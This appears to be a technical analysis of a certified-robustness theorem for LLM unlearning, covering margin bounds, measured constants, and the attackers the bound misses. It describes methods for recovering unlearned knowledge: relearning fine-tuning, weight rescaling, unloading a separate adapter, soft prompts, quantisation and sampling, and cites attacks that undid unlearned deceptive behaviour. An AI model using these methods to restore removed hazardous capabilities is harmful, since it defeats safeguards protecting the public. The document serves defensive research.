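Updating more weights doesn't necessarily mean taking longer steps. With Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, each weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate per step, so the length of a step across d weights is usually at most about √d times the learning rate. That limit is about 0.32 both for a LoRA addition with 10 million weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and for a full model with a billion weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

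G and L must be defined over the same weights that the step changes. A gradient taken only over a LoRA addition leaves out every direction the addition can't reach, so changing H alone doesn't make a G measured that way valid for a full-parameter attacker.

The theorem doesn't determine which kind of attack recovers more. Yin and colleagues call full-parameter fine-tuning the strongest attacker in their tests and suggest that it takes longer steps, but their results with twenty examples on the 1-billion-weight Llama don't support that ranking. Before Margin Calibration, the average ROUGE-L after an attack was 0.41 with LoRA and 0.40 with full-parameter fine-tuning. After Margin Calibration, the averages were 0.18 and 0.13, and LoRA recovered more on ten of the 14 models.

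### A simpler bound from the same assumptions

Yin and colleagues' proof bounds the gradient twice. G already bounds it at every point in the region, including the points along each step, so the extra allowance for the gradient changing during a step is unnecessary. The simplification below and the results that follow from it are not in their paper, but they need no new assumptions.

Draw a straight line from the released weights to the final ones. The region contains the whole line. By the mean value theorem, some point ξ on it satisfies

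$$m_\beta(\theta_N)-m_\beta(\theta_u)=\nabla m_\beta(\xi)\cdot(\theta_N-\theta_u)$$

The gradient at ξ is no longer than G, so after the same conversion to the hard margin,

$$\Delta(\theta_N)\;\le\;\Delta(\theta_u)+G\,\lVert\theta_N-\theta_u\rVert+c$$

The displacement ‖θ_N − θ_u‖ can't exceed Ns, so this bound is never weaker than Theorem 5. In the toy case, the budget falls from 2.12 to 2.10, or from 4.18 to 4.10 with the longer steps. That reduction is small, but this bound doesn't require estimating L.

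Using displacement instead of path length can matter much more, because fine-tuning on small batches tends to wander, with later steps partly undoing earlier ones. If 20 steps of 0.01 end only 0.05 from the start, the budget is 10 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the model at depth 2 is safe from that attack. Nobody can know the displacement in advance for an attacker who has the weights, but a fine-tuning service can enforce a limit on it.

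One way is to add a pull back towards the starting weights at every step. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses such a pull, called anchored weight decay, to limit how far safety training moves a reasoning model. Suppose each update adds a change of length at most 0.01 and subtracts a tenth of the current displacement from the starting weights. If d is the displacement before a step, the displacement after it is at most 0.9d + 0.01, so the displacement never exceeds 0.1. The lift budget is then 1.1, however long the customer trains. A single step in this scheme can be as long as 0.02, so Theorem 5 would give a budget of 204.1 for 1,000 steps.

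The smoothing becomes unnecessary too. The smoothed margin's gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the correct token's lead over each competitor, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. Raising β therefore makes L grow without limit, but not G. The proof can also use the hard margin from the start, with Lebourg's version of the mean value theorem, which allows corners. *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (2020) applies that version to individual training steps. With the hard margin, the constant c disappears, provided that G is the margin's steepest slope, corners included. If that slope were still 10, the toy budget would be exactly 2. This proof would also cover networks whose activation functions have corners, for which L may not exist.

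Rearranging the simpler bound gives a distance. An attack can bring the gap back to zero only if it moves the weights at least

$$\frac{-\Delta(\theta_u)-c}{G}$$

from the released model. This is a lower limit on what *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) calls the relearn margin, the smallest change to the weights that a successful attack needs, if success means closing the gap. (That paper defines success as the return of the undesired behaviour, which may happen earlier or later.) In the toy case, a model at depth 3 needs a move of at least 0.29. For a model at depth 30 with G = 200, the guaranteed distance is only 0.15. The paper's defence tries to increase this distance by flattening the forget objective around the unlearned model, while Margin Calibration works on the depth. A developer who reports depth without steepness has given only half of what the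 certificate needs.

### When curvature helps

L is useful if it replaces G instead of being added to it. Let g₀ be the length of the gradient at the released weights. At distance t from there, the gradient can be no longer than g₀ + Lt. Adding this up along a straight line of length D gives

$$\Delta(\theta_N)\;\le\;\Delta(\theta_u)+g_0D+\tfrac12LD^2+c$$

If the margin is fairly flat around the released model, this bound can be much tighter. In the toy case, the attacker can move at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. With g₀ = 2, the budget is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 2.10 from the simpler bound, so a model at depth 1 would now have a certificate.

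The curvature term grows with the square of the distance because a slope that starts gentle can keep steepening along the whole route. In this example, the two bounds are equal at a displacement of 0.8, and the bound with G is better beyond that. Theorem 5 has a smaller curvature term, ½LNs² compared with up to ½LN²s² here, but that doesn't make its bound tighter, because it already allows for the steepest slope at every step.

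g₀ also has a practical advantage over G, because a developer can calculate it from the released model and the forget set, whereas G requires finding the steepest point among all the weights an attacker might reach. However, L must hold over all those weights too, and is no easier to establish than G.

### Why the first term can't be smaller

A small example shows that a more careful proof cannot shrink the main term, NGs, further unless it uses more information about the model or the attacker.

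Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and a forget set of one question. The wrong token's logit is always zero, and the correct token's logit is g·θ, where θ is the weight vector and g is a fixed vector with norm G. The answer margin is therefore g·θ. Its gradient is g everywhere, so L = 0. The correct token has only one competitor, so c = log(1)/β = 0.

An attacker whose steps all have length s and point in the direction of g raises the margin by Gs per step, or NGs after N steps. With G = 10, s = 0.01 and N = 20, a gap of −2 rises to zero, which is the value Theorem 5 gives. Any general bound that depends only on G, the number of steps and their length must hold for this attacker, so it can't be smaller than NGs. Knowing g₀ wouldn't help, because here it equals G.

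Real attackers are in a worse position because they train on other text and so don't know which direction raises the margin on the held-out items fastest. If the cosine of the angle between their steps and that direction were 0.1, the lift in the example would be 0.2 instead of 2. The lifts measured on real models are far below their budgets. A tighter guarantee would have to limit what the attacker's data can reveal about that direction, so it would no longer cover an attacker who has the answers.

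## What happens when measured numbers are put into the bound?

Yin and colleagues measured the constants in Theorem 5 for three models, and none gets a certificate. Two had a margin gap below zero, but their lift budgets were 84 and 139 times their depth. The case for Margin Calibration therefore rests on the attacks Yin and colleagues ran. Those attacks lack a control that would show how much of the models' resistance comes from forgetting and how much from damage.

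### The measured constants

The three models are 1B Llamas that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors with gradient difference, NPO or UNDIAL and then gone through Margin Calibration. Yin and colleagues attacked each one with 20 steps of rank-8 LoRA on 20 forget-set examples. At every step they recorded the step's length, the length of the smoothed margin's gradient, and an estimate of how fast that gradient was changing. They measured the margin on 40 held-out forget items, at positions fixed before the attack.

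| Unlearning method | Steepest slope G | Curvature L | Path length | Lift budget | Measured lift | Starting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2,081 | 11,035 | 3.79 | 12,641 | 102.0 | −91 |
| NPO | 61.0 | 113.7 | 4.47 | 335 | 7.2 | −4.0 |
| UNDIAL | 10.5 | 21.4 | 4.11 | 53 | 1.0 | +1.8 |

The path length is the sum of the 20 step lengths. For NPO, the slope term of the budget is 61.0 × 4.47, or about 273. Curvature adds about 62 and smoothing adds 0.1.

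The measured lift is below the budget in all three cases, by a factor of 47 to 124. Staying below the budget was almost guaranteed, because given the proof, the inequality can fail only if the recorded constants are too small. That could happen, for instance, if the slope was steeper between two recorded points than at either of them. The comparison therefore tests the measurements more than the theorem.

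Yin and colleagues attribute the bound's looseness to a few steps with very large gradients, but the attacker's direction probably matters too. The gradient-difference model's margin rose by 102.0 over a path of 3.79, which is 27 per unit of distance, or 1.3% of the steepest slope. The rise was 2.6% of the steepest slope for NPO and 2.3% for UNDIAL. Multiplying each step's length by the gradient recorded at that step, then adding the results, would separate the two causes. That sum would still assume the worst-case direction, but it would use each step's own slope instead of the steepest one. Yin and colleagues recorded both quantities but don't report the sum.

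### Less than one step is certified

The UNDIAL model starts above zero, so it can't have a certificate at any budget. The gradient-difference model would need a depth of 12,641 but has 91, and the NPO model would need 335 but has 4.0.

Yin and colleagues say that the condition isn't met on these runs. They use the theorem to describe how the budget grows with the size of the attack, and rely on the attack results as evidence of robustness. In an appendix on full-parameter fine-tuning, however, they write that the calibrated models' survival is consistent with a depth greater than the budget for that attack. That is true only in a weak sense, because a model can survive an attack without a certificate, so its survival isn't evidence that the condition held. They measured no constants for full-parameter attacks, and with LoRA the depth fell far short of the budget.

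How small would an attack have to be for the certificate to cover it? Yin and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their constants. Under the simpler bound derived earlier, the longest certified path is the depth, less the smoothing error, divided by the steepest slope:

$$\frac{91-0.098}{2081}\approx0.044\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4.0-0.098}{61.0}\approx0.064$$

for gradient difference and NPO respectively. The average attack step was 3.79/20, or 0.19, for the first model and 4.47/20, or 0.22, for the second. The certificate therefore covers 23% of one average step in one case and 29% in the other. A fine-tuning service that relied on it would have to stop the customer before the first step was complete.

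The model unlearned with gradient difference has a shorter certified path than the NPO model, even though its margin is 23 times as far below zero, because its margin is also 34 times as steep. This is the trade-off between depth and steepness described earlier, although the two models also differ in unlearning method.

### Could better constants help?

The recorded constants are the largest values found along a single path. Theorem 5 requires the largest values anywhere in the attack region, which contains much more than that path, so measuring along the path can only underestimate them. The table also uses each step's actual length, whereas a guarantee fixed in advance must allow for every step being as long as permitted. For both reasons, a proper budget for this kind of attacker would probably be larger than the one in the table.

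A smaller region could have smaller constants. If the steep places lie far along the path, the slope near the released weights may be much less than 2,081. For example, if the slope were 200 within a ball around the gradient-difference model, and the ball's radius were at least 0.45, the certified path could be as long as 0.45, a little over two average steps.

To certify the whole 20-step attack, the steepest slope would have to be below about 24 for gradient difference and 0.87 for NPO. The measured lifts suggest that no valid constant could be that small. A rise of 102.0 over a path of 3.79 requires a slope of at least 27 somewhere, and NPO's rise of 7.2 requires at least 1.6. Adding each lift to its starting gap gives the same answer more directly:

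- Gradient difference: −91 + 102.0 = +11
- NPO: −4.0 + 7.2 = +3.2
- UNDIAL: +1.8 + 1.0 = +2.8

If these calculations are right, the attacks brought both negative gaps back above zero. In that case, no refinement of the proof could certify the models against those attacks, because the certificate would be false.

The sums are only a rough guide because they combine averages from different samples. The starting gaps are averaged over 200 forget items and the lifts over 40. The lifts also use fixed positions, unlike the ordinary margin gap.

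The sum for gradient difference looks especially doubtful. The reference's margin is −4.01, so a gap of +11 implies a margin of about +7, which would make the correct token about 1,100 times as probable as its strongest competitor. Yet this model's ROUGE-L on held-out items was only 0.158 after the attack. Perhaps the 40 items started much lower than the average, or perhaps many of the chosen positions held ordinary words, which the attack restored along with the model's fluency. Knowing the starting gap on the same 40 items would help to settle this.

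### What the attacks recovered

The main attack again uses twenty forget-set examples and rank-8 LoRA. The next table gives the average ROUGE-L on held-out items after that attack. The 3B and 8B averages are calculated from the scores Yin and colleagues report for each method.

| Model and benchmark | Methods | Without Margin Calibration | With Margin Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, TOFU | 14 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
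| Llama 3B, TOFU | 14 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B, TOFU | 13 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, TOFU | 14 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B, MUSE news | 13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Margin Calibration lowered the score in all 97 comparisons, including those with smaller forget sets and repeated runs. The version that uses the original model's margins as targets did nearly as well, with an average of 0.20 at 1B. The 13 comparisons on MUSE are weak evidence because the uncalibrated models barely recovered there, averaging 0.047 before the attack and 0.053 after it.

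Yin and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1 to 100. They describe the calibrated models' scores as flat in one place and slowly rising in another, and the second is closer. All 14 calibrated models at 1B recovered more with 100 examples than with 20, and their average rose from 0.18 to 0.27. The uncalibrated average rose only from 0.41 to 0.42, so the advantage from calibration shrank by about a third.

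RMU changed the most. After calibration, it scored 0.029 with 20 examples, 0.026 with 50 and 0.320 with 100. Without calibration, it scored 0.429 with 100. If the tests had stopped at 50 examples, RMU would have looked like one of the most robust models in the study. The tests end at 100, so they don't show where the rise stops. For comparison, Deeb and Roger's attacker trained on 628 facts.

Three stronger attacks covered five of the methods at 1B:

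| Attack | Without Margin Calibration | With Margin Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA, 20 examples (standard) | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Rank-32 LoRA, 20 examples | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning, 50 examples | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Trained prefix of 100 artificial tokens | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Calibration helped all five methods against every attack, but the size of the benefit depends on the attacker's settings. Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 32 increased the calibrated SimNPO model's score from 0.025 to 0.272 with the same number of examples. The trained-prefix attack, which does not change the weights, recovered almost nothing from the gradient-difference and NPO models even without calibration, so most of the benefit against this attack comes from SimNPO and CRNPO.

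Yin and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and trains a LoRA addition to raise the answer margin directly. It did slightly worse than ordinary relearning, averaging 0.154 compared with 0.179. Their conclusion that the defence doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance is probably too strong. The margin covers one position per answer, while ordinary fine-tuning trains on every token, so this attacker gave up most of the training signal. An attacker who knew the defence would more likely use a higher rank, more examples, or a search over learning rates.

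### Does depth predict recovery?

Theorem 5 limits the margin, not ROUGE-L, so its link to these scores is empirical. Yin and colleagues support the link with rank correlations between a model's gap before the attack and its score afterwards. The correlations are 0.91 at 1B, 0.89 at 3B and 0.78 at 8B.

Each figure pools uncalibrated and calibrated models, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Nearly all the uncalibrated models have positive gaps and high scores, and nearly all the calibrated ones have negative gaps and low scores. Two completely separate groups of equal size would give a correlation of about 0.75 on average even if the gap predicted nothing within either group. Recalculating from the printed scores reproduces the pooled values at 1B and 8B and also gives the correlation within each group:

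| Model size | Pooled | Uncalibrated only | Calibrated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 8B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

At 1B, the gap is somewhat informative about the score after the attack within each group. It is much less informative among the 13 calibrated 8B models, though that is too few for a precise estimate. At 8B, PDU had a gap of −243 and still scored 0.258 after the attack, while an NPO variant with a gap of −22 scored 0.023.

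A measure can also stop predicting recovery once developers train models to improve it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with J-Access, a score that translates activations in a model's middle and later layers into vocabulary and counts how often the forgotten author's name is among the top candidates when the model doesn't say it. Among ordinary unlearned models, those with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70). But when they trained models to lower the score, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55 while the share of held-out answers that the attack recovered rose from 28% to 39%. Margin Calibration hasn't failed this way, since recovery fell along with the margin. Still, the J-Access result is a reason to judge a calibrated model by attacking it rather than by its depth.

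Yin and colleagues also compared held-out items whose margin became positive during the attack with those whose margin stayed negative. The first group had an average ROUGE-L of 0.199 and the second 0.121, with a difference in the same direction for all 14 methods. They take this as evidence that rising margins bring the answers back. But 0.199 is still low, so even when the correct token had become the model's top choice at the chosen position, the answer usually shared little wording with the reference answer. A general return of fluency would also raise both margins and ROUGE-L.

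### The missing control

Yin and colleagues don't report a post-attack score for the retain-only reference in their text or tables. One figure plots post-attack ROUGE-L against utility and marks the reference, but the caption doesn't say whether they had attacked the reference.

The missing score could be high, since Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU from shared phrasing alone. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a different model. But the reference has also trained on the other 180 authors, whose answers have the same style, and the attack would give it twenty more examples of that style. If it scored around 0.4, the uncalibrated models' average of 0.41 would be weak evidence of recovered knowledge. The calibrated models' 0.18 would be well below the score of a model never trained on the forget set, which would suggest that calibration had damaged their ability to answer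 at all.

One of the paper's examples fits this reading. The model is asked to name an author born in Taipei, and the correct answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. After unlearning by gradient difference, the model gave a wrong name, and the attack restored the right one. After Margin Calibration, the model produced only a string of punctuation. Once attacked, it wrote a nearly fluent sentence saying that the name was not provided. The defence succeeded in keeping the name from returning, but the attacker had to use some of its 20 steps to restore ordinary English. For the same reason, RMU's jump at 100 examples could mean that the forgotten facts returned, or only that the model had relearned how to write an answer.

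Damage to general knowledge isn't the whole explanation. The calibrated NPO model at 8B lost only about one point on MMLU, yet it scored 0.053 after the attack. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and a model can still pick the right option when it has trouble writing sentences about authors.

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) had already warned that a model can reach a ROUGE score near zero by producing gibberish, so it takes the retrained model's score as the target instead of zero. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), who released the TOFU models and references that Yin and colleagues use, tested in *OpenUnlearning* how well ROUGE separates models trained on the forget-set facts from models that weren't. A randomly chosen model with the knowledge scored higher than one without it 79% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

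In relearning tests, Dorna and colleagues attack both the unlearned model and the reference. They divide the rise in the reference's score by the rise in the unlearned model's score and cap the result at 1, so a value of 1 means the unlearned model gained no more than the reference did. They also exclude models whose utility has dropped by more than 20%. That rule would probably exclude all 14 calibrated models at 1B, because their highest utility is 0.21, which is 22% below the uncalibrated average of 0.27.

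Song and colleagues ran the control on the same TOFU forget set. They trained both the unlearned model and the retain-only reference on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They counted an answer as revived if its ROUGE score was below half of the original model's before the attack and at least half afterwards, and subtracted the reference's revival rate from the unlearned model's. Their results also show that recovery can be low without the model being damaged. Some versions unlearned by gradient difference had a revival rate of only 2.5% and a utility of 0.56, though others had a revival rate of 80%.

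The control would have taken Yin and colleagues little extra time, since they already had the reference and their full sequence of calibration, evaluation and attacks takes about 45 minutes for a 1B model. A further test would measure the damage directly by fine-tuning the reference and a calibrated model on a few invented authors that neither had seen, then testing both on those authors. If the calibrated model learned them as quickly as the reference, its low scores on the forgotten authors would be much better evidence that the knowledge is hard to recover. Slower learning would mean that some of its resistance to relearning comes from a general difficulty with learning anything of this kind.

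## Which attackers and which kinds of recovery does the bound leave out?

If a developer did get a certificate from Theorem 5, using better constants than the measured ones, it would cover every attacker who moves the weights a short enough distance, but many attackers don't fit that description. The certificate would guarantee that one average stays below the retain-only reference's, but a lot of forgotten knowledge could come back without the average rising that far. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the limit on attackers in their limitations section, where they restrict the bound to "bounded-step weight-space attackers".

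### Longer attacks, and who could prevent them

The developer can make the attack region large enough to include every attacker, but choosing a smaller region to get a gentler slope gives up the guarantee against attackers who leave it. The total distance an attacker moves the weights matters most, and a certificate for one distance gives no protection against an attacker who moves them twice as far.

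A defence can fail quickly once the attack gets longer. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) attacked a model that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour, training it on pairs of examples to bring the behaviour back. After ten pairs, the model showed the behaviour on only 2.2% and 3.3% of held-out items in two runs. After twenty-five pairs, the figure was 88.3%. A guarantee that ended between ten and twenty-five pairs would not have covered an attacker who used all twenty-five.

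The budget doesn't limit the number of examples either. An attacker can make one pass over ten examples or a thousand, and a thousand passes may move the weights much further. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU. (This is another result that conflicts with the failed Wikipedia attacks described earlier.)

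Yin and colleagues define the budget but don't say who would enforce it. A fine-tuning service could, by measuring how far the weights have moved from the ones it originally released and scaling back any update that would take them too far. If it measured from the start of each job instead, a customer could submit the result of one job as the starting point of the next and get a new budget each time. Many training programs clip the gradient, but this barely limits the step when the optimiser is Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so shrinking every gradient tenfold leaves the steps almost unchanged.

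Once the weights are public, nobody can limit how far an attacker moves them. Yet *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* calls relearning the most practically relevant threat in this setting, and Yin and colleagues themselves describe an adversary who fine-tunes the released model. With a certificate for public weights, the developer would know how far an attacker has to move them, but not whether anyone will move them that far.

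The guarantee would still cover untried attacks within its class, which no finite set of tests can do. Yin and colleagues also stress that the certificate is a sufficient condition. An attacker outside the class may fail anyway, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

### Step length depends on how the weights are written

Two models can behave identically on every input and still be at different distances from recovery. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and the output

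$$f(x)=abx$$

Let the correct token's logit be f(1) = ab and its only competitor's logit be fixed at 3, so the answer margin is ab − 3. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves f unchanged for every x but changes the slope of the margin and the distance to a margin of zero.

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | f(x) = x | f(x) = x |
| Answer margin | −2 | −2 |
| Slope of the margin at the start | 1.41 | 10.0 |
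| Shortest distance to a margin of zero | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Steps of length 0.01 needed | 104 | 20 |

An attacker who has the first model can turn it into the second with two multiplications, using no data and almost no computing power. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5, because the rescaling moves the weights by about 9 units and so uses up any budget of ordinary size. But it means that distance in weight space is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. If a certificate for the first model covered attacks of up to 100 steps, an attacker could rescale the model and close the gap in 20 steps.

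The same is true of Llama models. Each MLP block contains a matrix whose output is later multiplied by a second matrix, so the attacker can scale the first up and the second down without changing the model's outputs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses such changes to show that recovery speed can vary while the information in the weights stays the same.

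LoRA raises a related problem, because the matrix it adds to the weights is also a product, a multiple of BA, where A and B are thin matrices. The developer can measure a step by how far A and B move or by how far the merged matrix moves. Yin and colleagues report step lengths and gradients for their LoRA attacks but don't state which they measured. The theorem holds for either choice if the slope, curvature and step length all refer to the same one.

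Which attackers a certificate covers depends on whether it is stated in terms of A and B or the merged weights. A certificate in terms of A and B applies only to attackers who train an adapter of the same rank, from the same starting values, with the same multiplier in front of BA. Doubling the multiplier doubles the slope at the start of an ordinary LoRA run, where B is zero, so the old constants no longer hold. A certificate in terms of merged weights would cover LoRA of any rank and full-parameter fine-tuning, as long as the merged weights end up close enough to where they started. This guarantee is more useful, but the measured constants may not be right for it.

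Experiments on the deceptive behaviour suggest that this matters in practice. The model that withstood ten pairs had its unlearning merged into the weights, and the attacker trained a new LoRA adapter. When the developer's edit was left as a separate adapter, ten pairs were enough to undo it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* concludes that merging delays relearning by a few steps but doesn't prevent it.

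Margin Calibration trains a LoRA adapter, which an attacker could leave unloaded if it were released as a separate file. Measured in the merged weights, this is one long step that removes the whole edit, and a budget for small steps would exclude it. It is also the easiest attack, so the developer has to merge the adapter into the model's weights before releasing them.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

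Some attackers never change the weights. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) separates relearning from two attacks on a frozen model, one that optimises text placed before the question and one that manipulates a direction in the model's activations. Theorem 5 covers neither, because fixed weights preserve the margin only on the original questions asked in the original way, and these attacks change the prompt or the activations.

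Yin and colleagues tested one such attack, a trained prefix usually called a soft prompt. They present Margin Calibration's success against it as evidence beyond the theorem's scope, which is fair, but the individual ROUGE-L scores vary a lot. The next table compares them with those from LoRA fine-tuning on a single example.

| Unlearning method | One-example LoRA, no calibration | Soft prompt, no calibration | Soft prompt, with calibration |
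|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.309 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| NPO | 0.245 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| SimNPO | 0.374 | 0.441 | 0.039 |
| UNDIAL | 0.280 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| CRNPO | 0.488 | 0.473 | 0.018 |
| Average | 0.339 | 0.260 | 0.072 |

On the uncalibrated gradient-difference and NPO models, the soft prompt did far worse than fine-tuning on one example, so it was too weak there to test the defence. SimNPO and CRNPO account for about nine-tenths of the total improvement.

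Damage to the model may explain part of that, since the calibrated CRNPO model scored close to guessing on MMLU and a prefix can't repair weights. Xu, Yue and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a collapsed Yi-6B model, where five worked examples in the prompt raised forget-set accuracy from zero to 0.01% and relearning raised it to 78.21%.

A developer could adapt the proof of Theorem 5 to soft prompts by treating the prefix's numbers as what the attacker changes. The developer would measure the starting gap with an untrained prefix, then find how steeply the margin can rise as those numbers change. This would be a separate certificate with its own constants, and a good certificate for the weights wouldn't help obtain it. The approach suits ordinary text less well, because one prompt can differ completely from the next and there is no small step to limit.

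### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation and pruning change the weights. The bound applies to them even without any training, because the proof uses only how far the weights move. The developer can treat either operation as a single step and check whether it fits the budget.

It probably doesn't. Suppose a model has a billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, nearly all of them between −0.06 and 0.06. Four-bit storage allows 16 evenly spaced values in that range, 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by about 0.0023 on average (in the root-mean-square sense). Over a billion weights that adds up to a distance of

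$$0.0023\times\sqrt{10^9}\approx73$$

Eight-bit storage gives a distance of about 4. Setting the smallest tenth of the weights to zero gives about 15, if the weights follow a bell curve. For comparison, the three LoRA attacks that Yin and colleagues recorded had path lengths of about 4, and the certified paths were shorter than 0.1. The comparison is rough because those lengths may refer to the adapter, but four-bit rounding clearly moves the weights a very long way.

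A long step isn't necessarily harmful. The bound assumes that the whole change points in the direction that raises the margin fastest, but rounding errors are mostly unrelated to the margin. Rounding is dangerous because it can undo unlearning directly. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.0131 to 0.0138, four-bit rounding in this example turns both values into 0.012, erasing that part of the edit. If this happens to most weights, the quantised unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantised original.

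Xu, Yue and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-bit quantisation restored forgotten behaviour. Their own attempt to restore it this way failed, but they used the collapsed Yi-6B model, so the failure is weak evidence about models that still work. Yin and colleagues did not test quantisation on their calibrated models, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* leaves it for future work. Many people quantise open models to run them on cheaper hardware, so even if nobody intends an attack, a developer should test whether quantisation restores forgotten behaviour.

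### An average can hide a recovered fact

Even for an attacker inside the class, the certificate limits only the average margin over the forget set. Suppose the set contains 100 facts. After an attack, 99 of them have a margin of −5 and one has a margin of +20. The average is

$$\frac{99\times(-5)+20}{100}=-4.75$$

This is below the reference's average of −4.01 from the 1B experiments, so the margin gap is −0.74 and the certificate's guarantee holds. But the guarantee covers only the average, and the model now assigns almost all of its probability to the correct token for one fact, which could be somebody's medical diagnosis.

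More than one fact can come back this way. If some margins are as low as −100, 95 facts could have margins slightly above zero while the other five keep the average near −5. Margin Calibration makes margins this low more likely, because it pushed some models' average margins to −80 or lower. The developer therefore can't use the certificate to derive a limit on the number of recovered facts without also knowing how low the remaining margins can go.

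The proof also works for one fact at a time, although Yin and colleagues don't use it that way. The developer would compare each fact's depth with its own lift budget and report how many facts have a certificate. Certifying single facts would be harder than certifying the average, because one fact's margin can be much steeper than the average margin, in which slopes in different directions partly cancel. The shallowest facts would lose their certificates first.

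The certificate also covers only one position in each answer, fixed before the attack. Suppose the fixed position for "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa" is the first word. An attack could leave "The" unlikely but make the name very likely after any opening. The model would then begin with "She is" and give the name anyway. A negative margin at the fixed position does prevent the model from reproducing that exact sentence if it always picks the most probable token.

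An attacker can also sample at random. If the correct token has a probability of 1%, its margin is strongly negative, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Sampling is most useful to an attacker who can recognise the right answer or check it elsewhere.

In one respect, the certificate is stricter than necessary. It fails once the average margin reaches the reference's level of −4.01, where the correct token is still typically far behind its strongest competitor. A developer who cared only about keeping the average below zero could add the remaining four units to the depth. For the calibrated NPO model, this would roughly double the certified distance, which would still be shorter than one average attack step.

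### Paraphrases, dangerous abilities and privacy

The average includes only the questions and answers in the forget set, in their original wording. Another wording has its own margin, with a different starting level and slope. Because of the squeezing effect, that margin may rise when the original wording's margin falls. A model that answers with a paraphrase of the forgotten sentence could therefore satisfy a certificate for the exact sentence. A developer could add paraphrases to the average, but the guarantee would cover only the original wording and the paraphrases added.

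Dangerous abilities are harder to list. Someone trying to make a pathogen more transmissible needs to solve problems that arise along the way, many of which won't appear in any forget set. A low margin on a thousand known answers does not bound what the model can work out from other knowledge it has kept. Yin and colleagues ran their relearning tests on TOFU and MUSE, so they have no empirical results on hazardous knowledge.

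The certificate does not guarantee membership privacy because it limits the margin in only one direction. It stops the model's confidence on the deleted text from becoming too high, but the deep margins that make a certificate possible can make that confidence unusually low, which can reveal which texts were deleted. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave for future work a stopping rule that accounts for membership tests.

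Relearning can also restore membership scores without restoring knowledge. When Xu, Yue and colleagues unlearned Yi-6B at the highest learning rate and then relearned it, the membership test's AUC rose from 26.1% to 74.5%, above the original model's 70.8%, but forget-set accuracy was still only 2.1%. Fine-tuning had again made the forget text more probable than the retain text. So even if the certificate limited how many answers an attacker could recover, that wouldn't limit membership leaks. Privacy needs a guarantee that compares the model with a retrained one.

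### Recovering hidden knowledge and teaching it afresh

Theorem 5 applies equally whether the attacker revives an answer that was still in the weights or teaches it to the model from scratch, because the lift budget doesn't depend on the attacker's data. A certificate therefore isn't evidence that unlearning removed anything.

A model can be certified and still keep all of its knowledge. Suppose the forget set has one question, and the developer adds a bias of −1,000 to the correct token's logit. The margin drops by 1,000 and the slopes elsewhere in the network stay the same, so the certified distance becomes very large. An attacker who looks at the weights would notice the odd bias and set it to zero, but that is a move of length 1,000, far outside the class of attacks the bound covers.

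Conversely, the retain-only reference, which unlearning is supposed to imitate, has no forgotten knowledge to recover. Yet it can't get a certificate against any attack, because its margin gap is zero by definition. The certificate also doesn't require the model to be useful, so a model that answers every question with punctuation could pass. Chen and colleagues rule this out in their definition of the problem, where a model whose utility has collapsed doesn't count as meaningfully robust.

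Removing information doesn't guarantee resistance either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives an example in which training never included the relevant dataset, yet a single step of fine-tuning produces the behaviour. It concludes that a guarantee against tampering must restrict how the attack proceeds as well as what the weights contain. Theorem 5 restricts how the attack proceeds but not what the weights contain.

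Sondej and colleagues take the attacker's data into account. They show that an attack confined to the strong directions, which fine-tuning on the forgotten subject favours, can't overlap with an edit confined to the weak ones. Their result allows much longer attacks than a limit on distance does. But it depends on what the attacker trains on, and even an attack with no overlap might produce the answers by another route through the strong directions. Theorem 5 covers that case by assuming the worst direction at every step, which is also why its budget is so large.

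## Can any other theory promise more?

Certified unlearning gives a stronger guarantee than Theorem 5 because it covers fine-tuning of any length, but the known methods add so much noise that a language model would stop working. Two other approaches concern how long relearning takes. One has produced only upper limits on that time, which are guarantees for the attacker, and the other has produced a proof that removing information does not by itself slow relearning.

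| Approach | What it assumes | What it limits | Can a developer compute it for a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5 | The attacker's steps have a limited length | The average answer margin after the attack | Roughly, but the measured constants certify less than one step |
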